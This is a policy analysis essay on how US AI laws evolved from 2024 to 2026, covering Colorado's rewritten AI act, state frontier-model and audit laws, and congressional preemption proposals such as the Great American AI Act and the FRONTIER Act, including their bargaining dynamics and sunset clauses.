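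Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed Colorado's AI law, and he asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only delayed the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis convened a working group that fall to resolve the disagreement.

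Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on its side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) recounts. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 act never took effect.

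The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs. Businesses mainly have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and give them ways to correct errors and appeal. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that a developer is now liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. A few provisions became firmer. For example, the new law requires the state to write detailed regulations, which the earlier law left optional.

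The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal but did not start it. Polis had wanted the law changed since the day he signed it, and the working group made its recommendations before the court order. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement, so even the act's main author had accepted that it needed to be narrower.

Because the 2024 act was not light, its fate is little direct evidence for or against the first-step or ceiling claims. But Colorado took back most of the act in two years, before any business had spent much on complying or any official had begun to enforce it. That counters the common argument that advocates should hold out for a strict law first because legislatures rarely take laws back. Still, Colorado ended up with more rules on automated decisions than most states have. Advocates who won a strict law and then lost most of it may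 have done no worse than if they had asked for notices and appeals from the start.

Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a bill that resembled Colorado's act, with duties of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 left those duties out. For private companies, it mainly bans building or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to hurt themselves. Texas had no earlier AI law of this kind that could have limited the new one, so business opposition and Colorado's troubles are likelier explanations for the narrowing.

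In 2024 Connecticut's Senate passed a bill much like Colorado's, and in 2025 it passed a narrower one. Both died in the House, largely because Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. On 1 May 2026 the legislature passed a bipartisan bill with safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Like Texas, Connecticut narrowed its proposals before it had a law, but it kept trying for longer and ended with rules on private companies' everyday uses of AI.

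### Which parts became stricter

The table scores each change on the parts of stringency. Texas and Connecticut are missing because they changed bills that had not yet passed.

| Change | Who is covered | Duties | Who checks | Blocking a release | Penalties and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Narrower | Lighter | Audits removed | Ban on unsafe release removed | Mostly lighter |
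| RAISE as passed to RAISE as amended | Mostly narrower | Lighter | New office added | Ban on unsafe release removed | Fines cut by 90% |
| SB 53 to Illinois SB 315 | About the same | Faster incident reports | Yearly audits added | No power in either | Higher fine for repeat violations |
| California before and after SB 813 and AB 1405 | Same | Same | Rules for auditors; audits voluntary | No power | Almost unchanged |
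| Colorado 2024 to 2026 | Still broad | Much lighter | Attorney General in both; regulations now compulsory | No power in either | Lighter for developers |

Requirements for outside checking are the only part of state AI laws that has mostly grown stricter since SB 53. No state has restored the ban on releasing unsafe models that was in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, and fines have stayed close to SB 53's. A company worried about where SB 53 leads should therefore expect audits well before licensing, at least from the states.

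The governors' preferences explain the moves toward lighter rules better than earlier laws do. Newsom, Hochul and Polis are all Democrats whose Democratic legislatures were willing to pass stricter rules than they wanted. Of the three, only Hochul had a lighter frontier law to copy, California's SB 53. Pritzker could have copied it too, but signed a stricter version. If SB 53 limited how strict New York's law was, it did so because Hochul already wanted a lighter one.

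That could change quickly. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and several states will have new governors after the midterms. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and MLex linked the demand for outside checks to incidents in which companies' own AI agents had behaved unexpectedly. If California requires audits in 2027, those incidents will be an obvious alternative to SB 53 as the explanation. The evidence the sponsors cite may help distinguish the two explanations, because the state's first summaries of incident reports and first recommendations for updating SB 53 are both due that year.

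## Congress and the dispute over overriding state law

In 2025, supporters of preemption in Congress asked the states to give up their AI laws and offered no federal rules in exchange. By November 2026, the main Democratic sponsor of a frontier AI bill was reportedly ready to override only state laws weaker than her bill. Congress had passed none of the proposals made in between, but supporters of preemption now had to offer more federal regulation in exchange.

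### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading champion, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

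Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and gave up in early December. Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI in November (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). When Congress did not pass one, he signed an executive order against state AI laws.

The order could not cancel state laws by itself, so it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband funds. An earlier draft had copied the funding threat from the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. An expert quoted there said that the Justice Department normally intervenes when Congress has clearly set a federal standard. Congress had not set one in this case.

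The order didn't stop states from passing AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its audit law the following spring. The Justice Department did join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 act, but the state's governor had wanted the act changed from the start.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI safety and discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while lawmakers in the states with the leading AI laws criticized it. Republican states had passed AI laws too, so the dispute did not follow party lines.

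### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan said that Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

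In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, she said, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard was just a moratorium.

The text, published as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), has five main provisions on frontier models:

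- Within a year of the law's enactment, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Within the same year, and every six months after that, they must hire a federally licensed outside body to audit them.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
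- Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day that it continues counts as a new violation.
- For three years, no state may pass, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, notes that some of the transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, California's light law. Congress therefore had an existing text to work from, as Illinois did.

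The audits would have gone further than those in Illinois, because auditors would have had to judge both whether a company had complied and whether its safeguards were good enough. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed only auditors independent of the AI industry, and it would have had to revoke the license of any auditor whose methods became obsolete. Bullock thinks that without such supervision, auditors paid by the companies they audit will compete to cause the least trouble, and he doubts that Illinois has the staff and expertise to prevent this.

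The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for the documents that companies publish. California's SB 53 has no such standard. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

Under the draft, a company could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office told him it might fix this.

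The federal fine for a violation lasting 30 days could reach $30 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties might still be milder in some cases, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for a repeat violation and do not clearly limit the fine for a continuing violation to a daily amount.

GAAIA would have given CAISI $100 million a year, somewhat more than the estimated cost of CAISI's part in Trump's existing AI plan. But it would also have given CAISI much more work.

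### What the states would have lost

GAAIA's preemption was much narrower than the moratorium. States could still have applied general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination, heard ordinary lawsuits for damages, and regulated what companies did with a model after releasing it.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law the draft would leave in place. Some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought courts would read it more broadly, because they tend to consider what a state law does in practice as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for instance, the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced California's ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as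 a command to slaughterhouses.

A state law on chatbots for children could fail in the same way. Even if it regulated only the companies that offer chatbots, they might be unable to comply unless the developer trained the model differently. This explains why GAAIA, a bill about catastrophic risk, alarmed people whose main concern was children. Bullock was unsure whether the bill would displace those laws, but he was nearly certain it would displace parts of Texas's AI law, Colorado's 2026 replacement act and a California law on disclosing training data.

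The timing also favored the companies. Preemption would have begun as soon as the bill became law, while the frameworks and audits could have started a year later. Since all three would have ended after three years, the states would have given up three years of their own rules for about two years of the main federal duties.

Within two weeks, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also objected to the clause. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks.

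Industry was divided. Hendrix lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

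Bullock called GAAIA the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that passing it as written would do more harm than good. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 were meant as a foundation, he wrote, and preemption would block whatever states would otherwise build on them in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He was equally hopeful about GAAIA as a federal foundation, because even if the Commerce Department enforced it poorly at first, the government would have legal powers ready for when officials took the risks more seriously. Bullock therefore accepted the first-step claim for both state and federal law, but objected that GAAIA would prevent states from developing their laws further.

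### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They dropped the draft's sections on subjects such as education and the workforce, and sorted developers by size. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each group also has the duties of the groups listed above it.

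| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body of whether its safeguards are adequate |

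Only the largest companies would have their safeguards judged, rather than their compliance. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still fall outside the top group because it had little revenue. He also notes that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would cover fewer of those models, and only Congress could correct that.

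The bill's biggest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

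The power is stricter than anything in SB 1047, but it also protects companies. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter on Fable 5 came without the hearing or written findings the bill would require. However, that letter relied on export law, so a future administration might try to avoid the bill's limits by giving a different reason.

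The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. King credits the change to criticism of GAAIA, including the state legislators' letter. But the bill's summary lists no expiry date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that this would restrict the states permanently. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin at once, although the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop.

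It is unclear whether the three existing state laws would survive. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations", which suggests that older ones would remain, but it also names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. If the laws survived, companies would have to meet both the federal rules and the state rules of 2026, but states could not add to their own rules. If the laws did not survive, Illinois's audits might never begin.

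Critics of GAAIA much preferred this version. King quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, describing it as "only the first step". He also wanted a bill that Congress could pass that year and the president would sign. Obernolte's statement emphasized clear rules for developers and did not mention further steps.

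The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no hearing or vote. If the House does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord and the November rewrite

In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that adopted one idea from the two House bills, outside auditing. The bills would put legal duties on companies in exchange for overriding state law, but the accord did neither.

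The accord might still have reduced the demand for a statute, as voluntary programs did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. It included most of the large developers, and Trump can point to it if he vetoes a bill. But it evidently did not satisfy Trahan, and companies that want protection from state laws still need an act of Congress.

After the midterms, Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead with her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the report, the new version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and have it audited. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one.

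That last change would make the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed, rather than a limit on how strict they could be. It would also make it hard for courts to decide which law is stricter, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and milder in another. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while the July bill would fine companies up to $1 million a day. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find New York's less strict and strike down its deadline too. If the court compared them one provision at a time, the deadline would stand, and companies would have to keep track of the strictest rule on every subject. Trahan could prevent this dispute by specifying in the bill how courts should compare the laws.

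### What a floor takes out of the bargain

| Proposal | New federal duties for developers | State laws it would override | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years, later five |
| GAAIA, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties that depend on size, plus emergency orders | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date |
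| Reported rewrite, November 2026 | More incident reporting; disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | Only less stringent laws | Not reported |

GAAIA and the July bill offered the same trade. Companies would accept federal duties in return for a limit on what states could add, as carmakers did in the 1960s. State legislators and safety advocates would give up some state laws in return for federal money, expertise and enforcement. A company gains if the federal duties cost less than the current and future state rules it avoids. Advocates gain if the federal law achieves more than the states would have without it.

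A federal floor would not protect companies from the stricter state laws they fear, so preemption would give most of them no reason to support such a bill. They might still support it if it kept the limits on emergency orders, which would protect them from another sudden shutdown. A safety-minded developer might also want its competitors to meet the same standard.

Advocates have good reasons to prefer a federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, but it may lose them the Republican votes that a ceiling was meant to attract. Jung argues that preemption will require bipartisan compromise even though all three branches of the federal government are now involved. Strict federal duties will also require bipartisan compromise because of the filibuster.

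### Did waiting make the terms worse?

Opponents of regulation now face worse terms than they did in early 2026, with heavier proposed duties and less promised relief from state law. The July bill was better for companies than GAAIA in one respect, because its limit on state rules had no expiry date, but that would help them little if the federal standard became a minimum that states could exceed.

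This looks like good evidence for the delay claim, but its strength depends on who refused which proposal. In 2025 the industry asked for preemption without federal duties and lost, so it did not turn down a moderate federal law that year. Its allies might have won over enough Democrats by offering a federal version of SB 53 along with preemption, but nobody tested that. The clearest refusal came in June 2026, when some industry groups opposed GAAIA. Labor unions and many advocates of strict rules opposed it too, and they benefited from waiting, because they had a narrower preemption clause within seven weeks.

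The change from the moratorium to GAAIA came five months before the election, so the election cannot explain it. Between the two proposals, several states had passed frontier laws, which gave Trahan a model to copy and something to trade away. Mythos had also made cyberattacks a pressing concern. At a May discussion reported by Broadband Breakfast, Jung had warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing differing laws. Delay can thus increase the concessions that supporters of preemption must make, even without a disaster.

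The election is the most likely reason for the change from a ceiling to a floor. In June, Axios expected that Democrats would probably replace the Trahan-Obernolte deal with their own framework if they won the House. Trahan's reported rewrite came after they won, when she no longer needed a Republican partner to pass a bill in the House. The AI security incidents of July to September may also have strengthened her position. The companies that refused GAAIA risked a worse deal by waiting, but the election could have gone either way, and they might have been offered something better by now if Republicans had kept the House.

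The delay claim is also about the rules lawmakers eventually adopt, and Congress has adopted none. A harsher proposal doesn't hurt a company if it never becomes law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GAAIA would have cost a company 4 and a strict federal law would cost it 8. If the company refuses GAAIA, there is a 25% chance of the strict law and a 75% chance of no federal law, which would leave only the cost of state laws. If state laws cost 2, refusing costs 3.5 on average, which is less than accepting GAAIA. If they cost 3, refusing costs 4.25 on average, which is more. A company confident that Trump would veto any strict bill could reasonably have refused GAAIA, unless it expected states to tighten their laws quickly.

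### Could the veto produce a light law?

The Cato Institute drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the election. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) accepted that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI rules. But any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred a light touch, so he saw an opening for light regulation that addressed the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

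If he is right, opponents of regulation lost less by waiting than Trahan's rewrite suggests. Negotiations with Trump might remove the emergency powers and the new audits, and the final text could be closer to SB 53 than to the July bill.

But preemption makes such a deal hard to reach. Trump has spent more than a year trying to override state laws, so he has little reason to sign a light federal law that leaves them in place. Democrats are unlikely to gain much from a light law that removes them, because they would lose Illinois's audits and whatever the newly Democratic states might pass. The veto could lead to no federal law just as easily as to a light one. Without a federal law, companies would face more state legislation.

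Both sides also have an alternative to compromise. Trump has the accord and the informal control his officials already exercise. Democrats can wait for a new president in January 2029 while their governors sign state laws. A serious incident would make waiting harder for both sides. Without one, compromise becomes less likely the more satisfied each side is with its alternative.

### What an expiry date changes

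An expiry date, or sunset clause, could make a compromise easier because neither side would have to accept it permanently. Under GAAIA, the frameworks, the audits, CAISI's new legal basis and the preemption of state law would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Trahan told Hendrix that she wanted a "forcing function", a deadline that would make Congress check whether the law was working. She contrasted this with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post, which Congress passed without a review requirement.

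A sunset clause weakens the ceiling claim by changing what happens if Congress does nothing. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, suppose the senator with the deciding vote most prefers a law at 4. If a permanent federal law stands at 3, she will accept a replacement only up to just under 5. If that law is about to expire and leave state laws equivalent to a national law at about 1, she will accept anything up to just under 7. Supporters of strict rules can ask for more because rejecting their proposal would no longer keep the light law in place.

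The same deadline can also end a law that would otherwise have survived. If the deciding senator most prefers a law at 1.5, she will let the one at 3 expire. If that law were permanent, opponents would have to pass a repeal through both chambers. A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side is better able to block a renewal, and nobody can know in 2026 which side that will be.

The most important question is whether the federal duties and the ceiling on state law expire together. Under GAAIA they would have, so companies that wanted to keep the ceiling would have had to accept the duties again, perhaps in a stricter form. If only the ceiling expired, companies would keep their federal duties and have to follow state laws too. If only the duties expired, the result would be a moratorium on state regulation.

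GAAIA's whistleblower protections had no expiry date, but they covered only reports of violations of federal law, so employees would have had much less to report once the frameworks and audits lapsed.

A deadline also supports the first-step claim because it guarantees another debate. From January 2028, CAISI would have reported to Congress every year on safety incidents, on which developers the law should cover, and on any legal powers CAISI lacked. Two reports would have arrived before the law expired at the end of 2029. CAISI could have asked directly for stronger powers, whereas the yearly recommendations under SB 53 concern only definitions. Its staff and the newly licensed auditors would also have had a reason to campaign for renewal, because some of their work depended on it. But the audits might have been running for only two years, which is little time to show that they work.

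Congress can also renew a law without rethinking it. In 1998 it barred states for three years from taxing internet access, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. GAAIA would have extended an expired 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information by ten years. Bullock feared that, even with its three-year limit, GAAIA would lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones.

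Cigarette law shows that a deadline can help both sides. The 1969 deadline led to the ban on broadcast advertising, but also to broader preemption of state law that never expired. AI companies could make a similar trade in 2029, accepting stricter audits in return for a permanent ban on state rules stricter than the federal ones.

GAAIA barred states from passing laws on model development as well as from enforcing them, so a state might not have been able to adopt a stricter law in advance to take effect when preemption ended. The older state laws would presumably have become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. Companies would then have faced the California, New York and Illinois rules of 2026, and each legislature could have added to them.

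If Congress passed a law in 2027 that expired after three years, it would come up for renewal in 2030, under the next president. Democrats who expect to win the White House in 2028 could accept a light law now and plan to tighten it then. Republicans who also expect a Democratic win would have good reason to insist on a ceiling with no end date.
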